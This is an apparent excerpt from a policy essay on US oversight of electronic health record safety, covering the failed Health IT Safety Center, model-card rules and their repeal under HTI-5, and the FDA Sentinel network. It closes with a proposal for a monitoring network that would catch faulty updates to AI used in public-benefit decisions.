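|---|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | Registration of EHR software and reports of dangerous incidents, suggested by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Software companies | Congress ruled out FDA regulation of EHRs in 2016 |
| March 2010 | A national database, suggested by an ONC working group | Doctors and hospitals, which could otherwise lose their EHR payments | The idea stayed in draft |
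| November 2011 | Incident reports and a national investigating body, recommended by the Institute of Medicine | Software companies, with voluntary reports from users | No mandatory system followed |
| 2014–2015 | A Health IT Safety Center, proposed by ONC and two other agencies | Nobody | Congress refused to fund it |

Jeffrey Shuren, the FDA's chief regulator of medical devices, testified in February 2010 that the agency had received 260 reports of potentially harmful health IT malfunctions in two years. The FDA had linked such malfunctions to six deaths and 44 injuries. David Blumenthal, who led ONC, was convinced that EHRs would make medicine much safer and described the reports as "anecdotal".

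Blumenthal had a point, because the reports had no denominator and so could not show whether patients were safer with paper records, which also cause errors. But Shuren thought the reports were probably the "tip of the iceberg", and later figures suggest he was right. By December 2010 the FDA had about 370 reports from nearly three years, or roughly 125 a year for the whole country. KFF Health News cites a later study that found more than 9,000 safety reports linked to EHRs at three children's hospitals over five years, or about 600 a year per hospital on average. Many of those reports probably concerned minor problems, and EHRs had become much more common by then, but neither difference seems large enough to explain why a single hospital recorded almost five times as many reports a year as the national regulator.

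The number of error reports the FDA received was also a poor guide to which products were dangerous. The agency had long treated health IT as low-risk because a doctor stands between the software and the patient. Most companies said their products were not medical devices and sent no reports, while Cerner, one of the largest, treated its products as devices and reported some errors. Ranking suppliers by number of reports would therefore have made Cerner look worse than companies that reported nothing.

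The Institute of Medicine wanted mandatory reporting for companies and an independent body to investigate incidents and publish its findings, as happens with air accidents. It also wanted hospitals to be free to discuss faults. Many contracts contained nondisclosure clauses, so staff might fear that sending a screenshot of a confusing menu to another hospital would break the law. The Institute had little evidence of how often these clauses deterred people, but considered restrictions on sharing such information the most critical barrier to patient safety.

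Richard Cook, a doctor on the Institute's panel, dissented because he thought the FDA should regulate EHRs as medical devices. He wrote that nobody knew how many people the software had injured because "no one has bothered to look for them in a systematic fashion".

### A safety centre that would not collect reports

Congress refused to give ONC $5 million for the Health IT Safety Center. In its budget request, ONC had promised "a robust collection and analysis" of harmful events involving health IT. According to Health Data Management's *Lack of Funds from Congress Leaves Health IT Safety Center in Limbo*, the $5 million was part of a $92 million request for ONC as a whole for 2016.

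ONC had meanwhile hired the research organisation RTI International to plan the centre with a task force of 27 people from hospitals, software companies, patient groups, insurers and federal agencies. The resulting *Health IT Safety Center Roadmap* estimated the full cost at $17.8 million to $20.6 million over five years. That was less than 0.1% of the more than $30 billion the government had set aside to help hospitals and doctors adopt the software.

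Before the task force began its work, however, the agencies that might have funded the centre had ruled out investigations, surveillance and direct data collection, which it would have needed to detect failures itself. The centre would instead have brought companies and hospitals together, studied evidence that others had gathered, and published solutions. If an update had caused the same fault in thirty hospitals, the centre would have found out only if several of them, or an organisation that already had their reports, chose to tell it.

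The task force had a reason to want a body without such powers, since a company might be less candid with an investigator. Its members repeatedly asked for a "trusted space" where companies and hospitals could examine problems together. But a body that depends on trust works best once someone knows about a fault. The national databank was already no longer under consideration when Congress refused the money, so the refusal stopped only a forum for solving problems.

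### The objections

In June 2014, four senior House Republicans questioned whether ONC had the legal power to create the centre. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, largely supported them in a January 2015 memo. The HITECH Act does not let ONC force private companies to comply with its standards, so the Service concluded that the centre could not be a regulator. It also doubted that ONC could run even a voluntary clearinghouse without explicit permission. Andrew Gettinger, who led ONC's safety work, replied that the centre would not regulate anyone and that the Service had overlooked some of ONC's powers.

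Congress could have settled this by passing a law. ONC asked for one but did not get it, although Congress gave it other powers, including the power to act against information blocking. Karen DeSalvo, who ran ONC at the time, told KFF Health News that she did not know whether someone had deliberately killed the centre or too few people had cared about it. ONC had six permanent directors in the ten years after 2009, and this turnover probably made the centre harder to establish.

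Hospitals and suppliers both worried about liability. Justin Starren, who directs a data science centre at Northwestern University, said any hospital that admitted its software could be causing deaths would soon have lawyers "lining up outside the courthouse door". Doug Fridsma, a former chief scientist at ONC, recalled that the industry wanted to know whether the centre's data might be used to punish suppliers. He also said nobody had agreed on who would pay for the centre in the long run.

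Some safety advocates worried that a company might take longer to repair a dangerous fault if a regulator had to approve every software update. This is a good argument against requiring approval in advance, but a duty to report harm after it happens would not delay a repair.

The agencies also promised that the centre would not duplicate existing work. Accreditors, insurers, software companies and others were already studying the problem, but each had only the reports that its own members or customers sent it. A body that combined these reports would have added something new.

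Don Rucker, who led ONC during the first Trump administration, saw little value in collecting reports of incidents "years and years" after they happened. He argued that newer technology makes errors easier to catch early, and that hospitals would share problems once they were free to talk about them. Rucker was right that old reports are of limited use when software changes often, but a reporting system can be fast. The vaccine network described earlier received new data every week.

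### What the 2016 law changed

The 21st Century Cures Act settled the argument over the FDA's role by declaring that EHRs are not medical devices, so the FDA lost the power to regulate them or track the injuries they cause. The Act also barred companies from enforcing contract clauses that silenced their customers, and allowed fines of up to $1 million for information blocking, which can include discouraging users from reporting faults.

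Hospitals therefore became free to warn one another but had no common place to do it. They can report problems to ONC, but KFF Health News found that these reports are exempt from public release and have the same legal protection as tax returns. This confidentiality may encourage hospitals to be frank, but it also prevents a hospital with an unexplained fault from searching the reports to see whether anyone else has had it.

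Under a rule it issued in 2016, ONC can also review certified software directly, order a company to correct anything that does not meet the certification requirements, and suspend or end the certification, according to the Federal Register (2025). One such order could protect every customer at once. But software can meet all the requirements and still harm people, as the states' Medicaid systems did despite passing their own tests. For example, a menu that lists penicillamine next to penicillin may comply fully, even though a prescriber could select the wrong drug by mistake.

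### Confidential reports to many organisations

Most shared learning about EHR faults now depends on voluntary reports. A hospital can send them to a *patient safety organisation* (PSO), which analyses reports from several hospitals and advises on how to prevent similar harm. Federal law keeps this material confidential, so a hospital can describe a mistake without giving evidence to a patient's lawyer. Members of the Safety Center task force said this protection had been essential to some research on EHR faults.

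The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of HHS, coordinates the *Common Formats*, a set of shared definitions and forms for these reports. If two PSOs use the same definition of a medication error, analysts can combine their figures. But people can only report what they know. A nurse may report that a patient received the wrong drug without realising that the menu was confusing. According to RTI International, identifying software as a factor in an incident requires a range of health IT expertise.

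PSOs, malpractice insurers, software companies and The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, also keep separate collections of reports. A fault that appears once in each collection may look like a rare accident to each organization, for the same reason that six regional desks would often miss the food-aid update. Fridsma told KFF Health News that regional PSOs are poorly equipped to oversee EHRs nationally.

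Large collections of incident reports are useful when someone analyses them. The Joint Commission examined its database of the most serious incidents and found that the leading health IT problems were confusing screens, poor support for staff's work and communication, and inadequate clinical content. A company could use these findings to improve its next product. They are less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether last month's update is dangerous, because that requires knowing which software version was involved in each incident and how widely that version was used.

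### Test prescriptions

A test from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that rates hospitals, is a better measure of how EHRs perform after certification because it does not depend on anyone reporting a mistake. Leapfrog supplies made-up patients and prescriptions that would seriously harm a real person. Hospital staff enter the prescriptions into the software their doctors use to prescribe drugs and record whether it warns them.

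Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) analysed the results from 2,314 hospitals in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018*. The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. For basic checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, it rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. For more advanced checks, such as whether a drug is safe given the patient's laboratory results, it remained lower, rising from 29.6% to 46.1%.

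After nearly a decade of federal payments and certification, the average system still gave no suitable warning for about a third of the dangerous orders. The software company may not be to blame for all of these failures. Hospitals decide which warnings to switch on, and many turn some off because doctors ignore alerts that appear too often. Unlike certification, which shows what a product can do in a laboratory, this test shows how it works after a hospital has set it up.

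The test is limited because hospitals choose whether to take it, and those that do run it themselves. A warning also prevents harm only if the doctor heeds it. The test would also miss the penicillamine mistake, because the tester chooses each drug deliberately. But it gives comparable results for thousands of hospitals without using real patients' records.

### The AI model card

Predictive tools are harder to check in this way, because there may be no agreed answer for a made-up patient. ONC's HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, instead required companies to disclose how their tools worked. If certified software included a predictive tool, such as a model that warns of sepsis or estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital, the company had to give users 31 facts about it, called *source attributes*. People often call this set of facts an AI model card.

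The attributes include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the company will maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the company had to describe uses the tool was unsuitable for. By the end of 2024, the company had to write the information in plain language and let users reach it from the software. HTI-1 separately required companies to manage the tools' risks.

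A model card gives a hospital something to compare with its own results. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model needed the company's accuracy figures to see how far the model fell short of them. But a model card would not have revealed a shared fault directly, because it contains no running count of errors and no list of other hospitals using the tool.

A card can also expose a flaw that error rates would miss. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a 2019 study of an algorithm that hospitals and insurers nationwide used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm treated high healthcare costs as a sign of high medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill they were.

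Any hospital that checked the tool's cost predictions might have found them accurate, and pooling the results from every hospital would have confirmed it. The flaw was the choice to predict costs instead of need, and it reached every customer. If a card had stated plainly that the tool predicted costs, an attentive reader could have questioned that choice before the hospital used the tool on anyone. But the card would not have measured the harm, and a reader who thought costs were a reasonable substitute for need would not have noticed the problem.

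### Why the government is removing it

In October 2026 ONC finalised HTI-5, which removes the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on January 1. The model card will by then have been compulsory for almost exactly two years.

ONC's first reason, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the final rule, is that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. In its December 2025 proposal, quoted by the California Department of Justice, ONC went further, saying there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute. Hospitals have little reason to publish such evidence, so its absence does not prove much. But it is plausible that clinicians rarely opened the cards, since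 few doctors have time during a shift to read about a model's training data.

Only two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their managers and software companies to "show me the source attributes!"

The second reason is cost. ONC argued that the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this figure is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, discounted at 7% a year. The figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, so it does not show how much the model cards cost. Some of the cost may move to hospitals, which will have to ask for the same information themselves.

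ONC's third reason is that the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare cover the safety of algorithms. This is less persuasive because, according to Nonalgorithmic, many decision-support tools in EHRs fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves them covered only by the discrimination rule. A model that performs equally badly for everyone might not break that rule.

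The proposal also criticised oversight as inconsistent, because ONC's requirement did not apply to other technology companies working in healthcare. HTI-1 applied only to certified software, so a hospital could receive a card for the sepsis model in its EHR but none for a similar model from a company without certified software. ONC could not easily have closed this gap itself, because its certification programme is voluntary and it has little power over companies that do not take part.

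The final rule still removes the model cards, but it is milder than the proposal in other respects. ONC originally wanted to remove 34 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes the final version as significantly scaled back. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software companies, welcomed several of the changes and ONC's decision to postpone its plans to alter the information-blocking rules.

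HTI-5 also deals with four criteria for public health reporting, which ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) lists as reports to cancer registries, electronic case reports, reports on antibiotic use and resistance, and healthcare surveys. ONC wants future requirements to rely on FHIR, a newer HL7 standard that lets one program request specific data from another. It wants to support public health uses, among others, but accepts that FHIR needs more work before it suits every purpose. A better format could help health departments, but a case report sent through FHIR would still describe a patient and would not show that the software had made a mistake.

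### Who reads a model card

A large majority of commenters opposed ONC's proposal to remove the model card requirement. Some argued that ONC had misjudged who would read the cards. They said a doctor at the bedside might never open one, but the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software would use it before the tool reached any patient. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but removed the requirement.

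Some evidence suggests that these readers exist. The guide *ONC HTI-1* includes the source attributes in a checklist for hospitals considering a clinical AI tool, and reports that several large academic medical centres have adopted the model card as a standard format. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems in 2025, according to the California Department of Justice. In a survey of the coalition's members, about 90% of the roughly 150 respondents rated transparency as important. However, people who join such a coalition are likely to say so, and the survey did not measure whether they read the cards.

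The stronger evidence comes from an investigation by California's attorney general, who began asking hospitals in 2022 how they dealt with racial disparities in the decision-making tools they bought. Many said they relied on the supplier's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally could not see how it worked because the supplier treated the details as proprietary. The hospitals answered before HTI-1 took effect, so their answers show what information they lacked without a card, but not whether the cards later provided it.

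California also argued that if the cards were hard to understand, ONC should have improved them. AAJ (2026), an association of trial lawyers, objected that HTI-5 would remove protections against errors in medical AI. AAJ's members may sue over such errors, so they have an interest in keeping information available, but the patients they represent share that interest.

Hospitals can still get the information by requiring it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that they demand all 31 attributes when they buy a tool and again with every model update. A large hospital system may well succeed, but small hospitals will find it harder because they often lack the legal expertise to negotiate with software companies, as the Institute of Medicine observed about nondisclosure clauses.

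Hospitals with separate contracts could also receive different information about the same model. One might ask how accurate it was in patients over 65, while another might ask only for its overall accuracy. Under HTI-1, companies had to answer the same 31 questions for every customer, so two hospitals could compare the answers about the same tool. If each hospital negotiates its own list of questions, they may no longer be able to tell whether they have the same version of the model.

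## Networks built to detect harm, and what one for public AI would need

In 2016, the year it lost its power over EHR software, the FDA announced that Sentinel, its monitoring network for medicines, was operating at full scale, according to FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. Congress had ordered the network in 2007 so that the agency could look for harm from drugs already on sale instead of waiting for reports. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink has done similar work for vaccines since 1990. In both networks, separate organisations keep their own records and combine only the results, which the thirty food-aid agencies could also do.

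Sentinel is much larger than the Datalink. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) counts 128.7 million people currently enrolled in the participating insurance plans and public programmes, including Medicare and Medicaid. The Datalink covers about 15 million people a year at 11 clinical sites, according to KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?* (2025).

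### How one query works

A few years ago, FDA staff read a published report about an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker. The agency knew little about how many children took such drugs or how often this happened to them, so it used Sentinel to find out. The Sentinel Initiative describes the stages of such a query:

1. Each insurer or health system converts its records in advance into Sentinel's *common data model*, a fixed layout for diagnoses, prescriptions and other details. It keeps the converted records on its own computers and runs a program that checks them for errors.
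2. The FDA sends a study design to an operations centre led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute.
3. The centre sends the same analysis program to every relevant site.
4. Each site runs the program on its own records and returns results that do not identify patients.
5. The centre adds up the results and reports to the FDA.

Suppose one insurer finds 12 episodes of low blood sugar among 40,000 children who started the drug, a second finds 9 among 25,000, and a third finds 2 among 10,000. The centre can calculate a rate of about 3 in 10,000 (23 ÷ 75,000) from these six numbers without seeing any child's record.

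This is a *distributed query*. Using the same program everywhere matters because an insurer that wrote its own might count only hospital admissions while another counted every visit to a doctor. Preparation still takes work, because the program that checks each site's data covers more than 900 parameters and staff at the site have to deal with the errors it lists.

In the beta-blocker case, the FDA considered the Sentinel results alongside case reports and poison-centre data, then added a warning about low blood sugar in children to the labels of the whole class of drugs.

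The Datalink has also kept records at the participating sites since 2001. Its researchers need a comparison group for their weekly checks, and choosing one can be difficult. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) explains that the few unvaccinated people in the Datalink often make a poor comparison, since they may differ from vaccinated people in health and in how often they see a doctor. Researchers can instead use past rates, or compare the weeks just after an injection with other weeks.

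### What the networks have found

Sentinel completed 784 analyses between 2016 and late 2025, which contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). More often, the results have been reassuring. Between 2022 and 2024, 17 studies helped the FDA conclude that it did not need to act.

Researchers compared nearly 23,000 pregnancies in which the mother had Covid-19 with other pregnancies and found no overall increase in harm to the infants. Low birth weight was more common after severe illness in the third trimester, but that affected fewer than 5% of the pregnancies.

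Another Sentinel study is closer to the problem in public AI. In 2020, US guidelines advised against giving steroid pills or injections to people with mild or moderate Covid-19. The FDA found that 9.4% of patients outside hospital in Sentinel's commercial insurance data still received them within two weeks of diagnosis, as did 16.4% of those in Medicare. Each doctor could see only a few of these prescriptions. The CDC used the results in a national warning to doctors.

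The Datalink's best-known result is also negative. KFF notes that studies using Datalink data helped disprove a link between childhood vaccines and autism.

Both networks are better for testing a suspected harm than for finding an unsuspected one. Sentinel can search for unsuspected side effects with software called TreeScan, which looks for unusual clusters across thousands of possible diagnoses. The FDA had done this for eight products by late 2025. The searches mostly turned up side effects that were already known. Two alerts led to further inquiries, and the FDA closed both at an early stage.

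The first suspicion often comes from someone's report. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article by the doctor Jake Scott, describes the case of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. In 1999, CDC recommended postponing further doses after the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a separate system that accepts reports from anyone, received 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants. Studies that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine came off the market.

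A pool for public AI would need reports from caseworkers and claimants for the same reason. It would have one advantage, however, because analysts would know to check whether the error rate changed after each software update.

### When Sentinel's data are not good enough

Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA judged that Sentinel's main system was insufficient to study each of 134 safety concerns. The FDA generally records these judgements only when it orders a company to do a study instead, so the number doesn't measure how often Sentinel fails overall.

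Excluding searches for unexpected harm in pregnancy, the most common reason was missing clinical details such as laboratory results, which affected 60 concerns. Diagnostic codes could not identify the condition well enough for 43 concerns. A shortage of patients was a reason for only three.

The required accuracy also depends on the question. Eight of the concerns involved a rare brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. Researchers already had a method for finding it in insurance claims, and about 90% of the patients the method flagged had the disease. The FDA still wanted either a review of medical charts or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the group these concerns were about.

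The FDA is trying to supply the missing clinical details by linking insurance claims to health records for more than 25 million people. That group is much smaller than the population covered by Sentinel's main database, which limits the studies the linked data can support alone.

### Money, politics and who may ask

Fees from drug companies pay part of Sentinel's costs. The current fee programme expires in September 2027, and the FDA will need new legislation to keep collecting the fees, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). In negotiations over the next programme, the FDA said it wanted money to maintain Sentinel, not to enhance it.

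In March 2026 the agency gave Harvard Pilgrim a contract worth up to $31.7 million to keep the network going for 18 months, according to HigherGov (2026). That is at most about $21 million a year, and the contract ends at about the same time as the fee programme.

For the next version, the FDA has proposed that its own staff run the analyses instead of a contractor's. It is also considering hiring a data broker to acquire, license and govern the data, according to its *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6*. Depending on the terms, insurers might then have less control over how others use their records than they have now.

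The Datalink's difficulties are more political. In the early 2000s, CDC let some outside researchers study its data. In 2004 it accused two of them, David Geier and his father, of violating research protocols, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. NBC DFW reports that HHS hired David Geier in 2025 to reanalyse vaccine safety data. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has cited allegations that information disappeared from the Datalink, but KFF found no evidence of this.

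Keeping data at separate sites therefore doesn't settle who may query them, or whether the public will believe the answers. Sentinel publishes the results of all analyses from its main system, along with the code for those that test whether a drug causes harm, so other researchers can repeat the work on their own data.

### What the general mandates lacked

HHS never settled whether CDC or ASPR would lead the national disease network. Sentinel has a named operator, and the FDA pays for its operation and decides what it studies. By contrast, many health departments set up electronic case reporting with temporary Covid-19 money.

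The monitoring networks start from a defined question, such as whether one drug raises the risk of one illness. The health IT mandates required hospitals to send several kinds of data for many purposes, none of which was finding faults in the software.

Records in the networks also identify the product. One of Sentinel's searches covered filgrastim-sndz, one company's version of a drug that several companies make. Similarly, a network for public AI would need to record the model version as well as the supplier.

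Denominators matter just as much. VAERS usually cannot turn its reports into rates because it doesn't know how many people received each vaccine. Analysts partly get around this with the *proportional reporting ratio*, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center describes. Suppose a complaints desk has 200 complaints about one benefits product, 30 of them about misread income, and 1,000 complaints about other products, 50 of them about misread income. The ratio is:

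(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 1,000) = 3

Under a common rule, a ratio above 2 is a possible signal if there are more than three reports and the difference is statistically significant. But the method can miss a product that makes every kind of mistake more often, because complaints about other problems rise too. It also cannot show whether the 30 complaints came from 1,000 claims or a million.

Finally, the FDA can act on what it learns. It can order a company to study a serious risk after approval, but the law requires it to decide first whether it could use Sentinel to answer the question instead. The Health IT Safety Center would have had no comparable power.

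### A minimum shared record

A network for public AI could start by having each agency report seven facts every month for each model version it used. Existing registers already have fields for some of them. The idea of combining them in one monthly record is inferred from how the health networks work and is not an official proposal.

| Fact | Why the network needs it | Existing precedent |
|---|---|---|
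| Use identifier | To follow a system when its name changes | US federal inventory, though agencies may remove it from public versions |
| Supplier | To find other customers | US, British and EU registers |
| Model and version | To separate agencies that have an update from those that do not | British records |
| Date of change | To compare results before and after | Nonalgorithmic's advice that hospitals demand new information with every model update comes close |
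| Number of decisions | To estimate how many people a fault has affected | British records ask how often a department uses a tool |
| Number reviewed | To turn mistakes into a rate | None of the three registers |
| Number reversed | To count the mistakes that reviewers found | None of the three registers |

The third row should cover both the product release and the base model, and agencies' contracts would have to make suppliers report changes to either.

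The reviewed cases also need to be a random sample. An agency could report appeals separately, since a sudden rise in them is still worth knowing about.

### How the record would expose a bad update

Suppose the thirty food-aid agencies each decide 1,000 claims a month and recheck a random 300 of them. Twelve agencies install version 5 of the product on March 1, while the other eighteen stay on version 4. The network's operator compares January and February with March and April.

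| Agencies | Decisions in each period | Reviewed in each period | Reversed before March 1 | Reversed after March 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve that installed version 5 | 24,000 | 7,200 | 288 (4.0%) | 360 (5.0%) |
| Eighteen that kept version 4 | 36,000 | 10,800 | 430 (4.0%) | 437 (4.0%) |
| One of the twelve, on its own | 2,000 | 600 | 24 (4.0%) | 30 (5.0%) |

If version 5 made no difference, a change as large as the one at the twelve agencies would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. A change as large as the one at the single agency would occur about 40% of the time, so its manager would have no reason to worry.

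The number of decisions shows the scale of the harm. If an extra 1% of 24,000 claims are wrongly refused in two months, 240 families are affected. The operator can also use the version field to identify the eighteen agencies to warn before they install the update.

The operator could not tell from these counts what went wrong, but it could investigate by sending the twelve agencies a program that sorts the reversed refusals by type of income and returns only the totals. If most of the extra mistakes involved one-off payments, the supplier would know to examine how its system handles them. This step would take more preparation than the monthly counts because the agencies would have to record types of income in the same way.

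### Objections and replies

Small agencies may not have the staff for these reviews. Filling in seven fields takes minutes, but if a reviewer needs 20 minutes for each file, 300 files take 100 hours a month. Reviewing 100 files a month would take each agency about 33 hours, but the twelve agencies would then need six months instead of two to gather the same evidence. Small counties could review fewer cases and larger agencies more, since only the combined sample needs to be large. States already recheck some food-aid cases to calculate federal error rates, and adding the model version to those reviews might supply part of the sample with little extra work.

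Privacy is a smaller problem for counts than for case files, though counts aren't always anonymous. If a county reports one decision and one reversal in a month, neighbours may be able to guess whose claim it was. The operator could combine several months or several small counties before sharing the figures.

A pool of identifiable records would be far riskier, partly because officials may later want to use it for other purposes. KFF Health News' *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* reports that HHS has sought identifiable patient data from state systems that hospitals and clinics use to exchange records. Some public health leaders objected and questioned whether this was legal. In Sentinel, by contrast, the organisations that supply data "maintain physical and operational control" over that data, according to an HHS privacy assessment.

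A central list of who uses which model could also help attackers. Someone who learned that version 5 failed to detect a certain kind of forged document would know which twelve agencies to target. The operator could limit access to the version field and publish a fault only after the supplier had repaired it. But secrecy can also delay warnings to other users, as when other customers of the WISeR suppliers had to wait months to learn about problems that CMS already knew of. A fixed deadline for publication would limit the delay.

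The incentives are harder to fix. An agency that wants to look good can review fewer cases or choose easy ones. Reporting the number of cases reviewed exposes the first tactic. An agency that finds no mistakes in 20 random files could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, so nobody should treat that finding as a good result. The operator could prevent the second tactic by choosing the files at random itself.

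Rewarding agencies for finding errors would create the opposite problem, an incentive to over-report. In October 2026, HHS proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries. Scott argues in the CIDRAP article that this would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. A programme that paid agencies for each completed review, whatever the result, would avoid both incentives.

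The most serious objection is that a reversal does not prove the first decision was wrong, since a family may win because it has sent a new document. Reviewers also miss mistakes. If they catch only 60% of wrongful refusals, the rise from 4% to 5% will appear as a rise from 2.4% to 3.0%. Detecting it would take about 11,500 reviews in each period instead of 6,700, but would still be possible, provided the reviewers were equally careful before and after the update.

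That condition can fail in a way specific to AI. If reviewers read the system's summary of a pay slip instead of the pay slip, they will repeat its mistake and reverse almost nothing. They need to work from the original documents, preferably without seeing the system's recommendation. Even then, unless someone from outside checks their interpretation of the rules, they will miss a misreading they all share, as states did with Medicaid renewals.

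### Database, queries or audits

A central database would hold copies of agencies' case records. Distributed queries would leave the records with the agencies, and in periodic audits, outside reviewers would examine a sample of files.

| Concern | Central database | Distributed queries | Periodic audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for small agencies | Converting and sending records | Converting records and running programs locally | Little between audits, more during them |
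| Privacy | Highest risk, since one copy covers everyone | Low, if small counts are combined | Auditors see full files, but only a few |
| Security | One valuable target | Details stay spread out, though the operator still learns of weaknesses | Few files to steal, but reports may describe weaknesses |
| Agencies reviewing less | Visible in the counts | Visible in the counts | Auditors choose their own files |
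| Reversals as a measure of truth | Repeats the agencies' judgements | Repeats the agencies' judgements | Auditors can decide each case again |
| Speed | Fast, if agencies send data often | Weekly in the Datalink, but slower for new questions | Slow |

Audits are the best check on whether decisions were right, but they are too slow to use alone. If auditors came once a year, a bad update would have been running for six months on average when they arrived. If it caused 300 extra wrongful refusals a month across the thirty agencies, it would have affected 1,800 families by then.

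A central database is easier to search than scattered records, and KFF acknowledges that the Datalink's structure makes analysis more cumbersome. But a central database also depends more heavily on one operator. AJMC (2026) reports on a study of 82 CDC databases that had been updating at least monthly in early 2025. By late October, 38 had stopped updating without explanation, and 33 of those contained vaccination information. If the operator of a distributed network stopped work, the agencies would still have their records, and another body could take over the queries.

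The three approaches can also work together. A central office could collect only the monthly counts, send out a query when the counts rise, and use occasional audits to check the reviewers. A county without the staff to run a query could ask its state to do so. Letting the supplier run the query would probably be cheaper, but the supplier would then be checking its own product.
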